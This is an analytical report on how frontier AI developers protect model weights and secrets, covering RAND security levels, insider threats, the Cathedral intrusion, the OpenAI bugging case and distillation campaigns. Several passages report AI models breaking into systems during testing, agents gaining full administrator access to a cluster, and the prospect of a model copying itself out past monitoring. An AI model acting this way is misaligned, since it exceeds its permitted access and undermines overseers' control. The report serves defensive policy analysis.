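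That support arrived almost three months after OpenAI had released Astra. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra earlier in the process, from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November, but AISI's results did not become public until 1 December. It is still unclear whether models that can get into a hardened network can also stay there unnoticed. AISI wrote in May that it was adding active defences to its tests, and tests on a range with a competent security team would show whether they can.

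## Protecting the model weights from theft

Zero Energy, the test range that both Astra models defeated, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AI developers run real networks of that kind, and a thief would most want to steal their model weights.

Theft of a model's weights would undo a developer's limits on release, as two of Anthropic's models show. Claude Fable 5 is public and Claude Mythos 5 is open only to invited organisations, but Anthropic (2026) describes them as "two configurations" of one model. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the two have identical weights, and Fable 5 differs in having classifiers that block a wider range of requests. Anthropic found that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where those classifiers are not triggered, and about as well as the less capable Opus 4.8 where they are. Because the classifiers are separate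 software, anyone who stole the public model's weights would also have the restricted model.

### Why security has to come before training and release

A developer cannot undo the theft of a model's weights the way it can fix a weakness in its classifiers. Security therefore has to be strong enough for a model's capabilities as soon as any checkpoint has them, which may be well before training ends.

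Some of the most valuable weights belong to models that will never be released. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a critical reading of the August report, describes an internal Anthropic model that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that the company does not plan to release. A security review triggered only by a proposed release would miss such a model.

Release increases the risk of theft because the model then has to run in more places. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, shows that customers could reach Claude Opus 4.6 through three outside cloud services as well as Anthropic's own. By August, Anthropic was warning that its exposure grows as it adds computing power from providers with uneven security. Copies can also build up inside the company. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes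 still keep weights on researchers' laptops. A reviewer should start by asking how many copies exist and where they are.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of weight security use a scale from the research institute RAND, introduced by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues in the 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. One co-author runs Irregular, the company that later tested Astra. Irregular's summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, counts 38 distinct ways of attacking the weights. The report assessed these for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to states. Each security level (SL) on the scale describes a system that would probably stop one class of attacker.

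| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Resources RAND assumed for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
| **SL2** | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
| **SL3** | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experienced people for several months, with up to $1 million |
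| **SL4** | Routine operations by leading state agencies | About 100 people for a year, with up to $10 million |
| **SL5** | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people for several years, with up to $1 billion |

The scale is useful because it makes a developer specify whom it expects to stop. "Strong security" could describe anything from SL2 upwards.

The resource figures measure attackers by staff and money, and they have become less reliable because AI models can now do some of the staff's work. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on the Zero Energy cyber range was $168, which is within the budget of RAND's amateur. A defence built to stop a $10,000 attacker in 2024 may therefore face a more skilful attacker with the same budget today. The range had no security team, so the result does not show that an amateur could steal an AI developer's weights. In *A Sprint Toward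 Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly dangerous.

Two later documents build on the 2024 report. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns the report's highest security level into 43 controls that supplement a US government catalogue of security measures. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the report's security levels to research know-how, which is harder to contain because it is spread across documents, conversations and people's memories.

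### Why the highest level is out of reach

When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its safety policy in February, it quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and "will likely require assistance from the national security community". A company cannot simply buy this protection, because attackers at this level have expertise years ahead of anything public. Its engineers would be defending against methods they have never seen and that perhaps only another intelligence agency knows about. Nevo has proposed a national effort to reach SL5.

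The SL5 standard is meant to provide protection against state attackers by 2028 or 2029. Its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staffing, because developers have to plan them years in advance. A company that waits until a model needs SL5 will therefore not have it ready in time for that model.

The shortfall extends below the top level. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor any other frontier developer could stop sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of zero-day exploits. Many state operations that RAND would place at SL4 could fit that description.

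Anthropic nevertheless recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry at two of its capability thresholds, one for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons and the other for models that could automate research. At its lower threshold for known weapons, it recommends only precautions against opportunistic theft. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so the company recommends no security level for a model whose main danger is hacking.

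The recommendation also depends on who might steal the weights. Anthropic recommends that developers defend against the strongest plausible attackers that are not bound by a credible safety regime. Countries or companies in such a regime would not have to defend against theft by one another. This could make the security target cheaper to meet, but it requires an international agreement that does not exist.

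### What developers say they do

Anthropic's February report says its security is meant to protect the weights from most non-state attackers, including criminals and corporate spies. This goal does not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with comparable resources, or insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

Because of that last exclusion, Anthropic appears to fall short of RAND's SL3 on insiders, even if it meets the level for outside attackers. SL3 covers insiders as well as organised criminals.

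OpenAI says it protects Astra's weights with encrypted checkpoints, access controls, limits on outbound data and systems that detect attempts to copy the weights out. The table gives the purpose of each of these measures and of the ten that Anthropic lists.

| Control | Developer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted checkpoints | OpenAI | A copied file is useless without the key |
| Limits on outbound data | Both | Copying a very large file takes longer and is easier to notice |
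| Access controls, including a second person's approval at Anthropic | Both | One stolen login or one dishonest employee is not enough |
| Detection of unusual activity | Both | Staff can stop a theft while it is under way |
| Only approved software on staff devices | Anthropic | Malicious programs cannot run, however they arrive |
| Physical security keys | Anthropic | A fake login page cannot capture everything needed to sign in |
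| Only approved devices | Anthropic | A login from an unknown computer fails |
| Hourly renewal of privileged logins | Anthropic | A stolen session soon stops working |
| Approved network locations only | Anthropic | Stolen credentials do not work from the attacker's own machines |
| Restrictions on cloud storage | Anthropic | Nobody can save the weights outside the protected area |
| Separate network zones | Anthropic | An intruder in a less sensitive system cannot easily move to the weights |

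The limits on outbound data work because the weights are so large. If they take up two terabytes, copying them takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second. The limit gives defenders time, but that helps only if they use it. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert about an ExploitGym run and let the run continue.

About half of Anthropic's controls limit what an attacker can do with a stolen login. That makes sense against criminals, who often get in with someone's credentials, but much less against a state that can bypass the login altogether. Encryption mainly protects copies of the weights in storage or in transit, because a computer has to decrypt them to run the model.

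The published reports do not show that Anthropic's protection of its model weights kept pace with its models' capabilities. Anthropic listed the same ten controls in August as in February, with much the same exclusions. Over that period, the most capable model it offered to outsiders changed from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5, which it kept from general release because of the model's cyber abilities. The controls may have become stricter, since Anthropic began its company-wide security effort in April.

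Google DeepMind is the most explicit about which security levels its models need. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends security generally in line with SL2 for a model that reaches its cyber threshold, and SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of its AI research teams. SL2 seems too low for the cyber case because, by definition, it is not expected to stop organised cybercrime groups, which would have an obvious use for a model that helps with severe attacks.

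The thief could also be an AI model. An agent that works inside the company already has a login and an approved machine, so several of the controls in the table would not stop it. In July, OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. Anthropic argues that it would detect and contain a model that tried to copy itself out. But thezvi is unconvinced that the company could reliably stop future models from doing so, and points out that Anthropic discovered the break-ins its models carried out during testing only when it reviewed old records. This is a fair objection to any argument that relies on noticing the attempt in time.

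### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems without defeating the company's own software. Four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral only months earlier. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral ran AI agents under Anthropic's programme for outside security researchers. Cathedral says the agents found a way in within 12 hours, through other companies' software for tasks such as sales and human resources.

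Cathedral's draft report says the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held some business contacts and basic user account records. The company said they had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems or the model weights.

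The AI startup Cathedral claimed to have broken into Anthropic's internal systems within 12 hours, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a summary of the Washington Post's account by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the 12 hours seem to leave out much of the effort. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix, and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

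The two companies still disagree about what the intrusion meant and whether Cathedral followed the rules. Cathedral called it evidence of a severe gap between new attack methods and the defences around America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications, had not fully followed the programme's rules and had not disclosed everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum.

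Cathedral and Anthropic both have reasons to favour their own version. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and three federal agencies had recently hired it, while Anthropic has customers to reassure. The most useful judgement comes from Alex Stamos, security chief of the software company Cognition, who reviewed the draft at the Post's invitation. Stamos thought that the researchers had found a significant problem and that, although connected third-party software is a difficult problem for every company, Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

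The intrusion is weak evidence both for and against the security of the weights. The separation between business systems and weights may have worked, or Cathedral may never have tested it, especially if Cathedral limited its access as it says. The intrusion is stronger evidence about Anthropic's basic precautions. The company's own policy gives central control of third-party applications as an example of how developers should prevent opportunistic theft at the lowest level of security it recommends.

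### How outsiders can judge claims they cannot fully see

Developers have good reason to keep some security details secret, since a full description of the defences would help an intruder plan. But a redaction can just as easily hide an embarrassing weakness. In February, Anthropic noted redacted text for only one of its ten controls. In August, it redacted its caveats on six of the ten and did not identify which six. Readers can tell that more than half of the controls have some limitation, but not whether any limitation is serious.

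Anthropic has written that states could probably steal its model weights. Outsiders can reasonably believe this because the company had little to gain from saying it. A claim that criminals could not steal the weights needs independent support, because a company has more to gain from making it.

Standard audits provide some evidence that a developer's model weights are secure. Anthropic says it has tried to align its security programme broadly with SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, two common information security standards, and with ISO 42001, which covers AI management. Trying to align with a standard is weaker evidence than passing an audit against it. Even a clean audit mostly shows that a company has suitable controls and follows them, not that a well-funded attacker would fail.

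Outside testing comes closer to answering that question. Early in 2026, an employee of METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI use and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Anyone testing the security of the weights would need the same freedom to attack. If the testers failed to reach the weights, a reviewer would need to know how long they tried and what access they started with, because they might just have run out of time.

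A developer can also show a trusted outsider the text it redacts. Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the text it had removed from a pilot risk report and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. When METR later reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 report, its version included five passages withheld from the public. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. This method would work well for weight security if the reviewers included security specialists. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out.

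A developer could publish the following without giving an attacker much help:

- which of RAND's attacker classes its security should withstand, and which it leaves out;
- whether the claim covers earlier checkpoints, test versions with fewer refusals, and copies held by cloud providers;
- who tested the defences, for how long and from what starting point, and whether they reached the weights;
- how many serious findings remain open, and how long repairs usually take;
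- who outside the company read the redacted passages, and whether they agreed with the redactions.

### Whether release should wait for protection against states

The first reason for waiting is that theft can't be undone. A state that stole a model like Astra could run it without safeguards indefinitely. Anthropic also expects theft to become relatively more attractive as developers check their customers more carefully and make distillation harder, so these safeguards increase the need for weight security.

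Anthropic's own statements strengthen the case. After its models broke into systems during testing, Anthropic wrote that it was "critical that alignment and security mature faster than capabilities advance", but its August report described models improving faster than defences.

But waiting for SL5 would delay release by two or three years, even if the new standard's target date is realistic. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, models' cyber abilities would double about five times in two years. During that time, defenders would lack the best tools for finding and repairing flaws, and less cautious developers could keep releasing their models.

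Delaying a release also does little to prevent theft, because the weights exist as soon as the developer has trained the model. A release adds copies and attracts attention, but a state that could break into the company could do so beforehand. To keep dangerous weights away from states, the developer has to postpone the training.

That raises the cost and makes competition a factor. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. It says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody waits. Anthropic's answer is a set of commitments that apply only when it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. It could hardly be confident while outsiders can inspect so little of any developer's security,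 so any agreement to wait may first require better outside checks.

There is also disagreement about how much a state would gain from stealing a model. A leading intelligence agency would mainly be able to run more operations at once. The commentary on the August report argues that GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, is already as capable as Mythos 5, but it gives no test results to support this opinion. If it is right, or becomes right within months, preventing a theft gives defenders a limited amount of time. That time could still be valuable if they use it to repair the flaws that the model can find.

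On balance, a rule that no model may be released before SL5 would greatly harm defenders and leave the weights almost as exposed as before. It would be better to require developers to show an outside reviewer, before a large training run, that their security could withstand the attackers who would gain most from the finished model. For models that can automate cyberattacks, that means at least SL3, including protection against insiders. For models well beyond Astra, it should mean SL4, and a developer that could not show this would postpone the run. The first company to accept such a rule would probably lose part of its lead, so governments have a strong reason to apply it to all developers at once.

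## Controlling risks from employees and other insiders

Most defences that protect model weights from outsiders work by detecting unauthorised people. They are much weaker against insiders, who already have a working login, an approved laptop and a good reason to be in the building.

### Who counts as an insider

A review should define insiders broadly. The *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* (2020) from the US cybersecurity agency CISA includes anyone who has or once had authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information, and it covers careless people as well as malicious ones. That includes senior executives, contractors, suppliers' staff, former employees, and honest employees who are blackmailed or threatened. A criminal who takes over an employee's account is an outsider, but the logs show only the employee's name, so the same controls must deal with insiders and with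 outsiders using their accounts.

| Insider | What they could reach before release | Why this is hard to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | Weights, earlier checkpoints, and test versions that rarely refuse | Their work requires some of this access |
| Security staff and expert testers | Details of unpatched flaws and safeguard failures | They need the details to get the problems fixed |
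| Contractors who rate a model's answers | An unreleased model, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Another company usually hires and vets them |
| Staff of testing firms and cloud providers | A model with reduced safeguards, or the machines that run the weights | The developer does not control their workplaces |
| Senior executives | Anything they can order someone to hand over | Subordinates may not feel able to refuse |
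| Coerced employees and hijacked accounts | Whatever the real employee can reach | The activity may look like ordinary work |

An insider can do harm without stealing the weights, for example by preparing an attack with an unreleased model whose refusals have been removed. The insider would get much of the benefit of a theft, but limits on outbound data would not reveal this misuse because it doesn't involve copying a large file.

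Contractors are easy to overlook because they are numerous and seem far from the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic acknowledged that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. A developer could make the same mistake with its cyber classifiers, so a reviewer should check that they cover contractors' traffic as well as customers'.

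### Six controls and what each prevents

NIST 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, has an entry for each of the six measures below. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic listed the catalogue among the standards it would align with where appropriate.

The first control is to limit each person's access to what their current work requires. If 300 employees can open a checkpoint and only 30 need it, removing access for the other 270 leaves fewer people who could steal it and fewer accounts an attacker could hijack to reach it. People often keep their old permissions when they change teams, so someone has to review the access list regularly.

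Requiring two people to approve access to model weights, as Anthropic does, prevents one dishonest or coerced employee from acting alone. The control works better if the person requesting access can't choose the approver. A thief with one accomplice among 50 possible approvers could defeat the control by choosing that accomplice, but if the system assigns the approver at random, the accomplice gets the request only 2% of the time.

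People can also start approving requests out of habit. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that employees' checks on commands from its AI coding agent appeared weak, probably because almost none of the commands were malicious and people had stopped being careful. A developer can test for this by sending approvers a few fake requests they should refuse.

Logs show who opened, copied or changed something, but they prevent little unless someone reviews them soon enough to act. The number of records makes this difficult. Anthropic's monitoring of its coding agents flagged about 10,000 items a week in early 2026. Software filtered and summarised them, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. The system was looking for misbehaving AI, but a company that monitored its staff as closely would face the same problem. A fairly small minority of employees had also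 opted out of the monitoring, in some cases because they worked with user data that needed more privacy. Those exemptions were reasonable, but they left some sensitive work less closely watched.

Screening is meant to keep out people with a history of theft, false identities or undisclosed ties to a competitor or foreign state. It does little to predict what the people hired will do later, when they may be in debt, angry with their manager or considering another job offer. Developers therefore need to repeat the screening for the most sensitive roles and require staff to disclose outside work. Nationality is a poor substitute for individual screening. The export-control letter that Anthropic received in June 2026 covered all its foreign employees, however trustworthy, and none of its American ones.

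Separation of duties makes it harder for one person to do something harmful and then hide it. An engineer who can change a model should not be able to edit the record of changes, and whoever asks to switch off a safeguard should not approve the request. This protects against theft and also against sabotage, where an insider alters a model or its test results without taking anything.

Removing access when staff leave stops them from later using accounts that would otherwise stay open. The developer has to cover building passes, personal devices and accounts with outside suppliers, and vendors need to tell it immediately when a contractor leaves. If a departing employee has access to model weights, reducing that access when they give notice is safer than waiting until their last day.

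All six controls fail if a senior executive can waive them. A chief executive who can order an engineer to skip the second approval can, in practice, access the weights alone. The system should reject such a request no matter who makes it, and the board should receive a record of every attempt to get an exemption.

These measures take substantial staff time. In 2025, Anthropic expected that meeting its security standard would require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks.

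### How Anthropic's policy has treated insiders

Anthropic has published more detail than most developers about which insiders its security is meant to stop. Its 2025 policy set a security standard, ASL-3, for models that could, for example, help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. The table shows how the company's approach to insiders has changed.

| Date | Document | Treatment of insiders |
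|---|---|---|
| Before 14 May 2025 | Policy, version 2.1 | The standard explicitly excludes only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" |
| 14 May 2025 | Policy, version 2.2 | The standard excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders |
| February 2026 | Policy, version 3.0 | Anthropic recommends that the whole industry restrict insiders, including chief executives, at its threshold for automated research |
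| February 2026 | Risk report | Anthropic's own protection still excludes sophisticated insiders |
| July 2026 | Policy, version 3.4 | The recommendation on chief executives is unchanged |

Anthropic described the May 2025 change as a "minor revision" to a footnote, but the footnote's definitions make it look much less minor. A "sophisticated" insider is anyone, regardless of skill, who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore promised protection against "basic" insiders, who lack such access, but excluded the employees who could steal the weights most easily.

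The definition also does not make clear whether a technician at a cloud company counts as an insider. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", but it defines insiders by their access to systems. The exclusion could apply to many more people than Anthropic's own staff if it covers everyone at a cloud provider who can get to the machines.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's change log. For biological weapons, it was mainly worried about many people using a model without its safeguards, which it thought was more likely to happen through a widely shared method of bypassing them than through theft. It also argued that employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal a model. For automated research, it was worried about sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't depend on theft.

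The argument about numbers is weak, because a single employee who leaked the weights could give everyone a model without safeguards. It is even weaker for cyberattacks, which the explanation did not discuss, because one capable group with a stolen model could do serious damage. The timing also invites suspicion, because Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it first released a model that had to meet it. The company may have been checking its rules before they applied, but an outsider cannot tell whether it did that or weakened the standard so that the model would meet it.

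Version 3, from February 2026, is much more ambitious. In it, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. It expects this to require controls on employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO". The July version, 3.4, has the same wording. Beyond theft, the recommendation explicitly covers internal tools that are less restricted than public products, and unauthorised changes to models.

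However, it applies only at the threshold for automated research, so it doesn't cover a model that is dangerous mainly because it can hack. Anthropic also does not promise to follow it unilaterally. In the February risk report, the company wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders would take investment "beyond what we've currently achieved".

Anthropic itself plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI analyse them for security threats, including worrying behaviour by staff. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's roadmap gives 1 January 2027 as the date for "moving towards" this. thezvi calls the new policy a plan rather than a set of commitments, and objects that if the industry recommendations describe what safety requires, Anthropic falls short of it whenever it does less.

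Anthropic worries about falling behind less careful competitors, which is a serious argument against pausing training. Insider controls add expense and inconvenience but don't require the company to stop training, so the same worry is a poor argument against them. Anthropic could commit to restricting its own executives' access regardless of what its competitors do.

### The recording device at OpenAI

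On 9 October 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff had found a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room around 30 September and concluded that someone had installed it two days earlier. Prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to use the room, where leaders often discussed unpublished research, the company's technical progress and its dealings with governments.

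OpenAI fired Alfozan. It said it had used its own models to understand the device and trace it to an employee, and that it had evidence of plans to place more devices. Tucker (2026) reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* that the company had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November. The single charge in the OpenAI case, intercepting oral communications, carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. A conviction would not by itself prove that he stole trade secrets or worked for a foreign government.

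ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026) reports that prosecutors described the former OpenAI worker as days away from fleeing to Saudi Arabia and said that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI venture. Prosecutors have not said why he wanted the recordings. His lawyers replied that he had bought his family's tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, for about two months of paternity leave, and had always intended to return.

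On 24 November, a judge allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond despite prosecutors' objections. The defence motion said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors objected that the defence had no support for assuming that their investigation was over. Constantin's *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (2026) reports that the trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

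Whoever planted the recorder, the case shows a gap in security plans that cover only computers. Encryption, login checks and limits on outbound data do not protect a spoken conversation. OpenAI found the device quickly, within about two days, but Tucker reports that the room had no security camera when someone installed it. A reviewer should ask who can enter the rooms where staff discuss unreleased models and unrepaired flaws, and how often anyone inspects those rooms.

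### Employees charged with taking AI secrets

The leading criminal case concerns Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a federal grand jury indicted in March 2024 on four counts of trade secret theft, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Prosecutors alleged that Ding moved confidential files from Google's network to a personal account while secretly affiliated with AI companies in China. They later added charges, and in January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

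Ding copied the files while he still worked at Google, so closing his accounts when he left would have been too late. Promptly reviewing file transfers would have had a better chance of catching the copying, as would requiring staff to disclose outside business interests and checking their answers.

Other prosecutions involve several people working together. The Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* describes the indictment of three engineers for allegedly conspiring to take secrets from Google and other companies and move confidential data to places including Iran. They are also charged with obstruction of justice. Two-person approval relies on colleagues acting independently, so a conspiracy between people who can approve each other's requests would defeat it.

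Prosecutors in these cases have not accused anyone of taking a frontier model's weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because they cannot charge thefts that no one has noticed.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Insider controls can also affect people who are trying to make a model safer. On the day of Alfozan's arrest, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company called their conduct a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information.

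The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside group that was evaluating OpenAI's internal monitoring. Korbak said that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what the company said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

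Both sides could be partly right. An employee whose job is to work with an evaluator can still share something the agreement with the evaluator doesn't cover, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly when the information embarrasses it. An outsider can't judge the case from the public accounts, which don't settle what the researchers shared, what the rules and the agreement with METR allowed at the time, or how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by people outside the safety teams.

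METR published its criticisms of OpenAI's monitoring 13 days after the announcement, so the dismissals did not suppress that evaluation. But this is little evidence against the chilling effect the three described. If staff become more cautious, they will withhold warnings, and outsiders won't be able to count how many.

### Protecting secrets without silencing safety concerns

The whistleblower provisions in California's and Illinois's AI laws would give limited help in a dispute like this one, because they cover reports to officials and responsible managers, not to a private evaluator such as METR or to a journalist. Federal trade secret law protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. That would not cover an employee who discloses a secret to warn about a dangerous model but does not suspect that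 anyone has broken the law.

Developers therefore have to write rules that let staff raise safety concerns. The simplest way is to restrict particular materials but not opinions. A company has good reason to forbid staff to share weights, source code or instructions for exploiting an unpatched flaw. It has much less reason to stop them from saying that a test was inadequate or that managers ignored a warning, because those statements don't help anyone break into a computer.

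Employees' contacts with evaluators need more precise rules because evaluators often have to see sensitive material. Before an evaluation begins, the developer and the evaluator should agree in writing on which employees may talk to the evaluator, which materials are off limits, and who can quickly answer questions about borderline cases. If the developer later suspects a breach of these rules, someone outside the team under evaluation should investigate, and the board should review any dismissal.

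Anthropic's policy includes some useful protections for staff who raise concerns. They can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously and choose who receives the report, with options including at least one executive who does not report to the official in charge of the policy. If the complaint is about that official, a board member must be among the recipients. The board receives quarterly updates on complaints, including those the company could not substantiate. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. However, these protections don't specify what staff may tell an evaluator.

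Greater secrecy inside a company can still weaken these protections. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to share fully unredacted risk reports with all staff who have regular clearance and instead promised to share them with at least 200 employees, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Limiting access to sensitive information in this way is reasonable, and other staff still get a version with few redactions. But Anthropic also relies on employees who read the full report to object if the public version is misleading, and with fewer readers, fewer people could notice. The company should make sure those readers include people from outside the teams that wrote the report.

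Staff activity logs detailed enough to reveal a thief could also show who contacted a regulator or complained about a manager. A developer should write down what its insider-threat team may search for, require approval from someone outside the management chain before a named employee's records are searched, and let the board's reviewers inspect those searches afterwards. Without these limits, employees have reason to assume that the company is also watching for critics, and the people most likely to notice a dangerous shortcut before release may keep quiet.

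## Protecting trade secrets and sensitive findings

Besides the weights, a developer about to release a model holds its training methods and source code, private tests, code partners have shared in confidence, and records of flaws the model has found in other people's software. The developer may mark all of this "confidential", but some of it would only cost the developer money if it leaked, while some would give attackers a way into systems the developer doesn't own.

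| Material | Main harm if it leaks | When secrecy can end |
|---|---|---|
| **Training methods and source code** | Competitors save money, and careless ones can build a similar model sooner | When the company chooses |
| **Private evaluation sets** | Later models may train on the answers, which ruins the test | When testers retire the set |
| **Partners' code** | The partner loses its own secrets, and attackers can search the code for flaws | When the partner agrees |
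| **Unrepaired flaws** | Attackers can break into systems that run the software | When users have had time to install a fix |
| **Safeguard failures** | People can misuse the model | When the developer has fixed them |
| **Launch plans** | The company loses control of its announcement | At launch |

US federal law treats information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. This commercial test doesn't depend on whether publication would endanger anyone. California's SB 53 lets a developer redact its published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers can check which of the four reasons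 the developer gives.

### Copying a model through its own product

A competitor can distil a model through ordinary product access by sending it many requests and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling another company's model against that company's terms of use.

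In that February post, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may not have looked unusual individually. In June, in a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign it knew of. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported this in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

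On 8 September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which also accused those four companies, along with StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also disputed DeepSeek's training cost figure of $5.6 million, saying it left out the cost of the copied data (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Three weeks later, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

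Most public replies have come from the Chinese government. The accused companies had not responded by 20 July, according to the Ukrainian-language report *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології* (Сизов, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique and said some American companies had disclosed using it on many Chinese models.

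That reply answers only part of the accusation, because American companies that distil openly available Chinese models are not doing the same thing as a company that opens thousands of false accounts. The objection about evidence is stronger. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers said in July there was little evidence that Moonshot had distilled its Kimi K3 model from American ones, and that some credited the company's own technical innovations.

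The September advisory was more specific, but its dates are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, although R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 only that August. Its list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. These may be careless details in an otherwise sound account. The American companies can count accounts and exchanges, so their claims about traffic are fairly believable. It is much harder to show how much that traffic improved the Chinese models.

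### Defences against distillation, and what a copy keeps

The three agencies recommend that companies detect suspicious accounts and patterns of use, subtly change the answers they give to suspected copiers, and share information with each other. Sharing matters because a campaign spread over several providers may look small to each one.

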